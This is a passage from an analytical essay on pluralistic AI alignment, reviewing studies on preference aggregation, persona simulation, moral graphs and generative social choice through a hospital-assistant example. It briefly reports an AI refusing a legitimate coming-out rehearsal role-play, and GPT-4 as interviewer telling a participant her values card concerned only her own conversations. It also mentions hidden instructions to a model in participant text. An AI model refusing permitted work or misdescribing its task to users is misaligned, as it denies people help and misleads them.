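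Under that test, Chloe wouldn't need as much bargaining power as the hospital. If the hospital's standard allowed false reassurance, her objection would count because it was reasonable, even if nobody else made it. But somebody has to know about her objection and judge whether it is reasonable. Before the meeting, the hospital could collect statements from patients, including those too ill to attend, and require the negotiators to answer each one. The hospital would then be using triangulation to set what the negotiators must discuss, but the negotiators would still make the decision.

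## Which differences between people a general model loses

The hospital's negotiators can only discuss differences between patients that somebody has noticed, and a model of people in general can hide differences in three ways. It can leave out a minority's view, as when 60% of raters prefer a blunt prognosis and the assistant becomes blunt with everyone. It can assign one meaning to a word that people use differently. Two patients may both ask for "the truth" when one wants survival figures and the other wants her doctors to admit how little they know. It can also represent everyone in a group by its typical member, so that a devout patient who asks about painkillers gets an answer about prayer.

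Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. A developer who records every rater's vote still won't know what each of them meant by "truthful", and one who trains a separate model for devout patients may still treat them all alike.

### What people ask for in their own words

Raters who click on one of two replies don't say why. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) instead looked at free-text answers from the PRISM survey. It asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries to imagine instructing an AI and to describe in two to five sentences how it should and shouldn't behave. The answers average 40 words.

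To count what people wanted, one researcher first read all the answers and made notes on 400 of them. The pair then adapted an existing list of values based on Schwartz's work, adding, for example, a code for whether an AI should seem human. The same researcher went through every answer and marked each value it mentioned as wanted, mixed or unwanted. These are some of the results, in numbers of people:

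| Value | Wanted | Mixed | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness and friendliness | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Seeming human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing the user | 12 | 5 | 265 |

About 49% of people asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other value. These low percentages don't show that different people want different things, although Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale draw that conclusion. Only 22% asked for politeness, but just four people asked for the opposite, and it is hard to believe that the rest don't care whether an assistant is rude. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge that in 40 words, people mention what comes to mind first and leave out what they take for granted.

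Values that some people requested and others rejected are better evidence. Some respondents wanted to feel that they were talking to a real person, while others wanted the AI to keep its distance, and a few found a humanlike AI creepy. Of the 207 who took a clear side, 63% wanted the AI to seem human. A pooled model would probably learn to sound human, against the wishes of the other 37%. Respondents also disagreed about guardrails. A rule that most users welcome can block a use that matters a great deal to a few. One respondent had wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, but the AI refused to play the parent.

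The people who asked for truthfulness didn't all mean the same thing. Most wrote only that the AI should be "factual", "accurate" or similar. Among those who explained further, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, some wanted expert consensus or reputable sources, and a smaller group trusted procedures such as peer review. Others asked for knowledge even if it is unpopular. One reply could often satisfy all of them, but a reply about vaccines that follows the medical consensus would disappoint someone who wants every view given equal weight. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe these groups with words such as "some" and "a few", so it isn't clear how common such conflicts are. The 21 categories that Vodrahalli and colleagues found behind raters' choices also fail to separate these meanings, because "accuracy" could cover any of them.

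A developer who trains on comparisons can learn from the replies people choose without having to interpret what they ask for. But people's choices may not match what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations between PRISM participants and AI systems. Twelve replies made factual claims, nine of those contained an error, and in two cases the user chose the reply with the most errors. Training on such choices would make a model less truthful, even if the people who made them had asked for truth.

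Many respondents also attached conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that comparisons between two replies can't capture these conditions. That seems too strong, because a reward model is given the request as well as the reply and can learn that slang is welcome when somebody asks for it. But it can't learn conditions that depend on who is asking if the data is anonymous. One respondent, for example, wanted answers in line with their religious views, which the request alone won't usually reveal.

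The counts are approximate. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two agreed only moderately (kappa was 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement). They differed most over friendliness and customisation. The first researcher had seen a language model's codes before coding the answers herself, and thinks this made her more likely to notice requests for obedience.

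### Models trained on different groups

A developer who suspects that groups want different things can train a model on each group's judgements and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, using judgements from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI replies to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The replies came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed, for example, to answer as a believer in patriarchy, so they contained much that raters could object to.

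People who rated the same reply gave it different scores about 85% of the time, though even a one-point difference on the five-point scale counted. Men saw less toxicity than women on average, and Black participants saw more emotional awareness than White ones. Ali and colleagues summarise the gender difference as men rating replies "18% less toxic", but the 18% is a difference in odds. If 30% of women called a reply toxic, the estimate implies that about 26% of otherwise similar men would.

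A person's group is a poor guide to her own judgement. Ali and colleagues measured how far people within each group agreed about toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. A model that learned the average woman's view of toxicity would still be wrong about many women.

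Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven small open models on one group's ratings at a time, using direct preference optimisation and the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the fine-tuned models' replies. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

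These differences are small but statistically significant, and they have the same direction in all seven models. But the models all learned from the same raters, so their agreement doesn't show that another sample of liberals and conservatives would produce the same gap. A useful check would be to train models on two random halves of the raters and measure how much the models differ.

The scores also can't show whether any group got the model it wanted. Black participants gave the original replies higher marks for emotional awareness than White participants did, yet the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower. Perhaps the more generous marks gave the models less to learn from, or perhaps Black participants recognise emotional awareness in replies where GPT-4o-mini detects none, and the lower-scoring model would suit them better. GPT-4o-mini applies one definition to every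 model, so its scores are compatible with both explanations. Two experts checked 50 of the replies and agreed with it 85% of the time, so it judges roughly as they do. The researchers could test whether the training served a group by asking new members of that group to choose between the models' replies without knowing which model wrote them.

Toxicity scores show only whether a model has become less rude, threatening or disrespectful by a stated standard, which a hospital would want to know. But an assistant that politely refused every request would get an excellent toxicity score without helping anyone.

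### Keeping every rating or taking a vote

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling raters who disagree about a reply's toxicity. The last column gives the change in the toxicity score relative to the same models without fine-tuning.

| Method | Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | All | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | One per reply | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | One per reply | −0.158 |
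| Keep one person's rating | One per reply | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | Roughly one reply in seven | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer. But averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all, which casts doubt on that explanation, because an average discards the disagreement just as a vote does.

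Majority voting may have done badly because there was rarely a majority. Each reply had about three raters choosing among five ratings. If they gave it 1, 2 and 5, the vote was tied and the researchers picked one of the three ratings at random, while the average was about 3. This would explain why voting did barely better than keeping one person's rating. Using only unanimous ratings had a different drawback, because it left the models far fewer examples to learn from.

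Even the method that keeps every rating uses them all to train one pooled model, so the finished assistant doesn't preserve the disagreement between raters. For a rater who found the original replies acceptable, the method that changed those replies most may have been the worst of the five.

### Models that speak for a group

A developer can also replace raters with a language model told to answer as a member of some group. Companies already sell simulated research participants of this kind. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested the practice on four models from 2023, including GPT-4. They recruited 3,200 people and compared 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. They asked open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today or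 what the person thinks about immigration. For comparison, they asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it.

For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote about themselves. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it explained that it couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues compared the answers on six measures of similarity for each of the four models. On what life is like for the group, answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so a model learns about a group from anyone who mentions it, including outsiders. The effect did not appear in tasks with less room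 for personal experience, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

On nearly every measure, 100 answers from a model also differed less from one another than 100 answers from members of the group. When the researchers sorted answers into five positions, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote complaints that others ignored their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they", although one human respondent used both "he" and "they".

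Wang and colleagues attribute this sameness to the way language models learn to predict text. Training minimises the cross-entropy,

−Σ p(y) log q(y),

where p(y) is how often answer y occurs in the data and q(y) is the probability the model gives it. They argue that this favours the most likely answer. But the sum is lowest when q equals p. If 70% of a group's texts support a policy and 30% oppose it, a model that predicts 70 and 30 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that exaggerates the majority to 90 and 10 has a loss of 0.76. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, accordingly expect the same objective to help a model learn the range of opinion in a population, provided it sees enough text from that population.

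So the sameness probably has other causes, such as text that doesn't identify its writers and later training that rewards answers raters like. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later training is the cause in the GPT models. Safety training can't be the only cause, because a model whose developers had removed moralising replies from its data also gave uniform answers. The cause affects how long the problem should last. Wang and colleagues expect it to persist in newer models trained the same way, but they make no such claim about models trained on text linked to its writers' identities.

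Simple fixes helped only a little. When GPT-4's word choices were made more random, its answers turned to gibberish before they became as varied as people's. Using a name typical of Black Americans instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" usually brought answers closer to what members of the group wrote, but a gap remained. A developer who only wants variety doesn't need demographic labels. Invented personas with details such as a cat and a favourite meal produced at least as wide a range of answers on most of the models, without the "Hey girl!" that GPT-4 often opened with when answering as a Black woman.

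The lack of variety persists in models newer than those of 2023. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues cited by Ali and colleagues, found that the preferences of 21 leading language models varied significantly less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. The study compared whole populations, so it doesn't show whether newer models have become better at representing a particular group.

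### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues propose three ways for one model to serve people who disagree. An *Overton pluralistic* model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political views that the public finds acceptable. A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

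Overton pluralism includes minority views and can show that a request has more than one meaning. If asked for the truth about a prognosis, the assistant could explain that this might mean a median, a range or an account of what the doctors don't know. But somebody must decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and requiring a minimum level of support, which would exclude the rarest views. A rule that is too lenient would present fringe opinions as equal to well-supported ones. Listing the options also doesn't choose between them, and a frightened patient may not want a survey of what other patients prefer.

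This form is closest to what chatbots already do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary training is compatible with it, because longer replies tend to include a few perspectives anyway. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, consulted several models that each represented a community and used another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to give several perspectives directly.

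Steerable pluralism helps a minority when someone has thought to include its perspective. It does least to stop a group being reduced to its typical member, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can lead to stereotypes. An instruction such as "Answer as a devout patient would want" risks the errors that Wang and colleagues found. Narrower attributes reduce the problem, and the narrowest describes a single user, which is why *Reflections and New Directions* counts personalised models as a kind of steerable pluralism.

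A steered model can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well language models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy in their final decisions even though some followed the intended reasoning much more closely than others. A model might likewise predict that a devout patient will refuse a treatment without knowing whether she objects to the drug or to missing a religious service. Rescheduling the treatment could resolve only the second objection.

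Distributional pluralism keeps a minority's share of the answers, which is useful for simulating a population or trying out a survey. It works poorly for an individual patient, who would get a blunt or a gentle prognosis at random. The method also repeats common opinions even when they are harmful, and it can match the share of people who say "truthful" without showing what any of them mean by the word. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard alignment training may make models worse at matching a population's distribution of answers.

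Combining two of these forms could preserve some of the differences within groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, separates how a model should respond to disagreement from whose judgements should define success. It identifies an opportunity for "group-conditioned" Overton pluralism, in which a model shows the range of reasonable views within a group. Asked about devout patients, such a model would report that some want a chaplain present when they receive bad news and others want only a doctor, so a nurse reading the answer would know to ask each patient.

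### Telling real differences from noise

A defender of general models can reply that many of the lost differences aren't worth keeping. Raters get tired, misread replies and click at random, and some of the remaining differences come from a liking for bullet points. A model that tried to respect every difference would imitate people's mistakes. According to Ali and colleagues, Kraus and Kroll (2025) propose a framework for separating noise from meaningful disagreement, and argue for preserving the disagreement in tasks that involve personal values.

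The most direct test is to ask the same people again. Suppose each person rates a reply twice, a few weeks apart, with other replies in between so that she doesn't remember her first answer. Her rating is

m + d + e,

where m is the average rating for that reply, d is her lasting difference from the average, and e is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. If the e terms on the two occasions are independent, the covariance between people's first and second ratings equals the variance of d. Dividing it by the total variance of the ratings gives the share of the disagreement that lasts. With a total variance of 1.2 and a covariance of 0.3, the share would be a quarter, and most of the disagreement would be noise that a developer could reasonably average out. With a covariance of 0.9, three quarters would be real.

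Ali and colleagues' main ratings don't allow this calculation because no one rated the same reply twice. The low agreement among women, for example, could mean that women differ from one another in what they consider toxic, or that many of them answered carelessly despite the attention checks.

Even a lasting difference in scores may reflect only how people use the scale. Someone who consistently scores every reply one point higher than other people do still ranks the replies in the same order and wants the same assistant. Black participants' higher scores for both sensitivity and emotional awareness might be partly a difference of this kind. Researchers can check by subtracting each person's average score from their individual scores, or by asking people to choose between replies instead of scoring them.

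Shallow tastes can last too, so researchers need another way to test how much a preference matters. They could check what a person would give up for it. A patient's taste for bullet points is shallow if she would drop them for a reply with one more useful fact. Bashir's wish to have his daughter there when he gets his results matters more to him if he would wait a day for her. Researchers could also check whether a preference predicts a person's choices on topics she hasn't yet discussed. An assistant can still satisfy shallow tastes, since giving one patient bullet points doesn't affect another. They should count for less only when preferences conflict.

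People can also change their answers for good reasons. A seriously ill patient may want the figure on Monday but not on Thursday, after a scan. Her change of mind would count as noise in the retest, and averaging her answers would make her look indifferent, when she cares very much on both days. If changes like hers follow events in people's lives, the assistant should ask each time.

### Whether triangulation flattens people too

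A few recorded statements also give a reduced picture of a person. The assistant has only Chloe's remark about false reassurance, so it may come to treat her as a patient who can't bear comfort. That would reduce her to one remark, much as a general model reduces the people in a group to its typical member.

The PRISM answers show how much a short statement can leave out. A patient who tells the hospital that she wants the truth probably also wants kindness but didn't think to mention it. The question also affects the answer. PRISM's instructions gave professional assistance and storytelling as examples of different contexts, and many respondents then asked for different behaviour in those two contexts. If the hospital's form mentions family members, more patients will express a view about them.

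Turning what people say into entries in a record also loses differences between them. Two researchers who read the same short answers often assigned them different values, and an AI that condenses an hour's conversation into one line faces similar choices. The assistant should therefore keep the person's own words next to its summary. It must also fill the gaps in the person's record, and it may do so with stereotypes. A model that knows Bashir's age, religion and eyesight along with his one request may write to him as if he matched outsiders' idea of such a man.

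The person can repair some of this damage because the record is in words. Chloe could add that she still likes to hear good news when it is true, but she has to know that the entry exists and have the energy to correct it. The assistant could help by predicting her answer to a new question before she gives it. If its predictions are often wrong, it has recorded too little about her or misread her words, and it should ask her more before acting on what it has.

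## Whose preferences are counted

A patient's preferences count only if someone asks for them, she can recognise herself in the resulting description, and her answer can change the outcome. She can correct what the assistant has recorded about her only if somebody has asked her. A hospital could meet some of these conditions without the others, for example by asking every patient and ignoring their answers, or by describing a patient accurately from other people's data without speaking to her.

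A developer who trains a pooled reward model collects preferences from whichever raters the company can hire, few of whom will be seriously ill. The raters cannot recognise themselves in the model, because it scores replies and does not describe people. Each rater does have a slight influence on the scores. If 500 raters compare a blunt prognosis with a gentle one, one changed answer moves the split by 0.2 percentage points.

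With triangulation, the hospital has asked only Ana, Bashir and Chloe. Each of them can read an entry and say whether it is right, but their influence varies. All three reject a comforting untruth, so the assistant would still avoid one if the hospital deleted Chloe's entry. If it deleted Bashir's, the assistant would lose its only evidence that some patients want the figure later. A good way to test an entry's influence is to delete it and work out the answer again. If deleting a patient's entry never changes the answer, she has no say in what the assistant does, even if the entry describes her accurately.

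### From an interview to a moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure that starts with individual people's statements, as triangulation does, and ends with guidance for one AI model that serves everyone.

The method begins with an interview conducted by GPT-4. The participant picks a difficult request that someone might send to a chatbot and says what the chatbot should consider when answering. In the trial, one request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework, and one from somebody asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Many people start with a rule or a slogan, so GPT-4 asks what good thing the rule protects, when they last faced a similar choice, or whom they admire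 for choosing well. It keeps returning to what they paid attention to when they chose.

GPT-4 then writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The list leaves out purely practical criteria. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want one that is open and has a quiet space for an intimate talk, but only the intimacy would go on the card. If GPT-4 judges that an earlier card has the same meaning, the participant sees the earlier card and says how well it fits.

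Next, participants compare values. By Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a particular context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B there. A might clarify what was really important about B, or balance B with other things that matter. GPT-4 writes stories about invented people who move from one value to another. In one, somebody wants to instil discipline because it leads to a sense of achievement, then realises that curiosity can lead to that feeling more effectively. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.

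If a majority says yes, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one and labels it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The values and arrows make up the *moral graph*. To find the best value for a context, the software uses PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values. Developers could then train a model to follow the top value in each context, a step the paper leaves for later work.

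### What 500 Americans endorsed

The trial recruited 500 people to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought the graph was fair. They also ran two consultations of 300 Americans each on Polis, where people vote on one another's short comments. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

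These answers are decent evidence that people recognised themselves, since a participant is well placed to judge whether a card describes her. But people may accept a card because it is hard to disagree with, and another result from the trial makes this plausible. When participants chose which values would be wise for their request, they picked cards written for that request 38.2% of the time and cards written for other requests 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise well, but it might also mean that the cards are too broad for people to tell which request they belong to. Asking participants how well a stranger's card describes them would help settle this, because the 89% figure would be weak evidence if most people said the stranger's card fitted them too.

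The 89% figure for fairness covers only the position of each participant's own value, not the whole graph. Participants saw that value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether its position was fair. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the same 89% as the share of people with a lower-ranked value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because someone can accept that her value was ranked fairly and still think it is the better one. Nobody in the trial saw how a model trained on the graph would behave, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether the right people had taken part.

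One interview, printed in full, shows how a card can leave out part of what a person said. A Christian woman began by saying that abortion was murder and that the girl should not have one. In answer to GPT-4's questions about her own life, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant and that she now looks to the Bible for guidance. GPT-4 then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which told the chatbot to help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card concerned only her own conversations, although the trial was collecting values for a model that would answer everyone. She objected again and finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", a condition that the card doesn't contain.

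Her card then lost to one that has the chatbot consider a person's relationship with her faith and conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present the case as a success because the interview moved from a slogan to something more personal. But leaving out her condition was a moral decision about which preferences to admit, even though there are good reasons for a public chatbot not to treat every other religion as false. The interview presented that decision to her as a description of what she valued.

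### The weighting inside "wiser"

Klingefjord and colleagues want the values of people with relevant experience to rank higher without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are. To test this, they found 60 interviews in which the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. These produced 20 values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the interviews, or about 13. As the software added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. They write in the paper's summary that expert values "often" rise, but this test follows one value for one request, and about 47 of the 60 interviews produced a different value.

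PageRank can produce this result because it gives some judgements more effect than others. In its usual form, each value starts with 1 point and receives 85% of the points of any value that leads only to it. Suppose three values with 1 point each all lead to value X, and X leads to value Y. Then

X = 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55, and Y = 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02.

Y wins with one arrow, although X has three, so the people who judged the step from X to Y affected the result more than those who judged any other step. Klingefjord and colleagues want this effect, and compare it to filling a job by following a chain of referrals instead of holding a poll. The chain works only if people who think X is wiser than the earlier values would also agree that Y is wiser than X. The trial offers some evidence that this holds over a single step.

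So "wiser" brings in a weighting, but participants control only part of it. GPT-4 chooses which values to pair and writes each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. A majority may say yes because the value is wiser or because the story is persuasive, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. A researcher could test this by having GPT-4 write a story for each direction of a change and showing the two versions to different participants. If most people also approved of a parent who moved from curiosity to discipline, the arrow's direction would depend on how the story was written. The trial's graph contained only one small circle of values, each supposedly wiser than the last, which may show that Americans agree or that GPT-4 is consistent in which changes it presents as improvements.

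The procedure also relies on majority voting, even though it avoids choosing the most popular value. Each arrow in the graph needs a majority, and the graph doesn't record those who said no.

### From the assistant to the hospital

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), three of whose authors had earlier developed the moral graph, argues that aligning an AI with what people value is not enough if the institutions around it have other goals. On a social media platform, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement, then a count of daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. A patient's wish to hear the truth from someone who has time for her could similarly become a satisfaction score, and then a line in the hospital's annual report. The assistant might follow her wish while the hospital uses the assistant as a reason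 to shorten appointments with doctors. Checking that patients have influence therefore requires looking at the hospital's decisions as well as the assistant's replies.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record what people care about in a structured form that includes reasons and social context. Values cards are one example. A thick model is meant to distinguish an addiction, a passing fad and a lifelong commitment, which an ordinary list of preferences treats alike. It should also preserve the reasons behind a disagreement, whereas a ranking records only that people disagree. For example, one group may want free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits because harmful speech threatens people's dignity.

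Using a thick model of values would change which preferences count, because somebody has to decide what qualifies as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to recognise what most people would accept as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. That test most disadvantages a minority whose values most people don't understand. Edelman and colleagues reply that a thick model restricts only the form of a value, not its content, but the Christian woman's interview shows that restricting the form can also exclude content. They call the approach "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The paper gives developers more to check, but little new evidence that the moral graph would pass those checks.

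### A guarantee for groups above a certain size

The moral graph does not guarantee that a minority of a given size will appear in the result. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives that guarantee for a narrower task, summarising many people's opinions in a short list of statements. Its method uses a language model to predict how a given person would rate any statement, and to write new statements that a group would rate highly.

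Suppose the hospital wants five statements to represent 100 patients. The model writes a statement for which the 20th-highest rating among the patients is as high as possible. The 20 patients predicted to rate it highest are matched with that statement, and the process repeats with the other 80. After five rounds, every patient has a statement.

The guarantee is called *balanced justified representation*. For n people and k statements, there must be a way to match each person with one statement on the list, so that each statement gets n/k people (rounded up or down) and no group of people meets all of these conditions:

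- The group has at least n/k members.
- For some rating t, there is a possible statement, on the list or not, that every member would rate t or higher.
- Every member rates her own matched statement below t.

Fish and colleagues prove that their process always meets this standard if the language model answers perfectly. Suppose 60 of the 100 patients want a blunt prognosis and 40 want a gentle one, and each group likes only its own kind of statement. The list must then contain three blunt statements and two gentle ones. If it had only one gentle statement, 20 of the 40 would be matched with a blunt one, which is just enough to violate the standard. A majority vote would give none of the 40 a statement they like.

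A group of 19 has no such protection. A larger group may not get much either, because the guarantee is violated only if every member is dissatisfied. If 20 people want the same statement and one of them gets it, the other 19 have no claim. Having a statement on the list also gives nobody influence over the assistant, since the hospital could publish all five statements and still have the assistant give every prognosis bluntly.

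Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, limit the total length of the list instead of the number of statements. If nine people out of ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading. Their rule would give the majority's opinion nine tenths of the space. They also prove a weaker guarantee for a language model that makes mistakes. The larger the mistakes, the larger and worse treated a group has to be before the guarantee rules out its neglect.

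Fish and colleagues tried the original method on abortion policy. They collected opinions from 100 US residents and produced five statements: three clearly pro-choice, one clearly pro-life, and one expressing unease about abortion but support for its being legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". They chose the matching that gave the highest average rating, so this figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. When they simply asked GPT-4o to write five representative statements, the figure was 78. So most of the success came from using a capable language model and matching people with one of five statements, and much less came from the method behind the proof.

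The first 100 people gave their opinions but never saw the statements the model wrote from them. The second 100 recognised their views in statements they had not helped produce. Neither group had any influence on abortion policy. The pilot is therefore good evidence that people can recognise their views in such statements, but it does not show that the same people were asked for their views, recognised them in the statements and could change a result.

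### The risks of choosing particular people

A hospital that consults only a few patients can easily miss a need that others have. If one patient in ten needs an interpreter who isn't a relative, the chance that none of three randomly chosen patients needs one is 0.9³, or 73%. With 20 patients it falls to 12%. If only one patient in a hundred has the need, even a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it.

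People who agree to take part also differ from those who don't. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) report in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that only about 8 to 13% of people invited to a citizens' assembly usually accept. These assemblies bring together a cross-section of the public to discuss a policy, sometimes over many weekends. Organisers balance the members by characteristics such as age and sex, but this may not correct for differences in who has the time or energy to attend. Suppose a fifth of a hospital's patients are seriously ill, and 2% of them accept an invitation, compared with 12% of the others. Overall acceptance would be 10%, and the seriously ill would make up only 4% of the panel.

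Those who do attend aren't equally good at explaining themselves. In the abortion pilot, participants wrote between 124 and 1,324 words. Fish and colleagues had a language model summarise the answers before it wrote the statements, partly to reduce bias from writing styles. An interviewer can help someone who struggles to put her wishes into words, as GPT-4 did for most people in the moral graph trial, but the more it helps, the more of the resulting card comes from the interviewer. Group discussion adds another difficulty. Revel and Pénigaud note that the bonds formed in an assembly can lead people to care about one another's good, or merely to conform.

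A small panel also gives people more reason to exaggerate, because one dishonest patient on a panel of three can change a hospital's policy, while one dishonest rater among 500 changes little. Chloe says she would *never* forgive a false reassurance. If the assistant treats the word "never" as a veto, other patients will soon learn to use it. Klingefjord and colleagues expect their interviews to make exaggerating somewhat harder, because people have to describe choices they have actually made. They found that participants who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else, but that test concerns sincere people, and they leave deliberate manipulation for later work. If a language model reads the answers, a participant could also hide instructions to the model in her text.

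Whoever sets up the panel has influence too. Revel and Pénigaud point out that an assembly's sponsors choose its experts, its priorities and usually its question, and that assemblies have struggled to reframe that question. If the hospital asks patients how the assistant should give a prognosis, they may not get a chance to say that a doctor should give it instead.

Like a negotiation over the assistant's standards, a panel leaves out people such as future patients and those too ill to attend. A general model can at least estimate what an absent person would say, but the hospital may wrongly treat that estimate as the person's own answer.

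### Prediction and consent

Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, asks people to vote on one another's statements. Most people vote on only a few, so software predicts the rest of their votes, reportedly with an accuracy of 75 to 80%. If a participant voted on 10 of 100 statements, the software would predict her other 90 votes, and at that accuracy around 20 of them would be wrong. She can't correct them because she has never seen those statements.

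Better predictions would reduce the errors, but even a correct prediction is not consent. If a surgeon correctly guesses that a patient would agree to an operation, he still has to ask, so that she learns what he proposes, takes responsibility for the choice, and can refuse or change her mind.

Revel and Pénigaud make a similar argument about politics, giving three main reasons why an accurate AI system shouldn't replace voting. People can't give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand, and a language model's way of weighing their words is much harder to follow than a count of votes. Nobody can hold the model to account, because it can produce a plausible reason for any result without being committed to it. And if people believe a system knows what they want better than they do, they will find it hard to contest its conclusions.

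Revel and Pénigaud also deny that a "collective will" exists for a system to discover. What a group appears to want depends partly on how somebody asks the question and combines the answers, and Arrow's theorem shows that every way of combining them has faults. This limit applies to a panel of patients as much as to a reward model. A commentary in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) raises a related worry that the phrase "will of humanity" could suggest that humanity has a single set of goals, or that a poll is enough to find them. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that combined answers can help a group understand itself and put pressure on decision-makers, but should not bind anyone.

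Their own proposal has a similar weakness. They imagine an AI that helps each person reflect on an issue and then summarises everyone's considered views, possibly without a table of predicted votes. They admit that this would make the summary harder to check and that the AI might influence people while helping them think.

The argument against binding uses of predictions is strongest for laws, which people can't opt out of, and weaker for an assistant's opening tone, which a patient can change with one sentence. The worse a decision could be for a patient and the harder it is to reverse, the less a hospital should rely on a prediction. But a trained assistant can bind people without anyone deciding that it should, if the developer trains it on predicted preferences and patients can't change its manner.

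For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as the AI's list. The organisers would adopt the list only if none of the participants' statements revealed a large enough group that the list neglected. The decision would then rest on real ratings instead of predicted ones, but people who can't vote would still have no say. For an unconscious patient, the best available guide may be a prediction based on what she once said, but her doctors should record it as a prediction and ask her as soon as she wakes.

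Some people lose even in a real vote. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) studies what political scientists call "losers' consent", which is when those people still accept the decision as legitimate. Its system uses an AI interviewer to record people's backgrounds, predicts their support for a proposal, and lets others explore how experiences and beliefs relate to support and opposition. People on the losing side can therefore see more than the vote total. But the system did not consistently make participants more curious about one another or more willing to engage, and seeing opposing views sometimes drew attention to what divided them.

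## How much one person's answers should outweigh everyone else's

When a decision affects only one patient, such as how Bashir hears his prognosis, the assistant doesn't have to balance his wishes against other people's. It still has to work out what he wants, and it usually has only a few answers from him and thousands from other people. His answers may be careless or unclear, so the other answers can help even though they describe different people's preferences. Partial pooling uses both, and relies more on his answers as he gives more of them.

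### The partial-pooling formula

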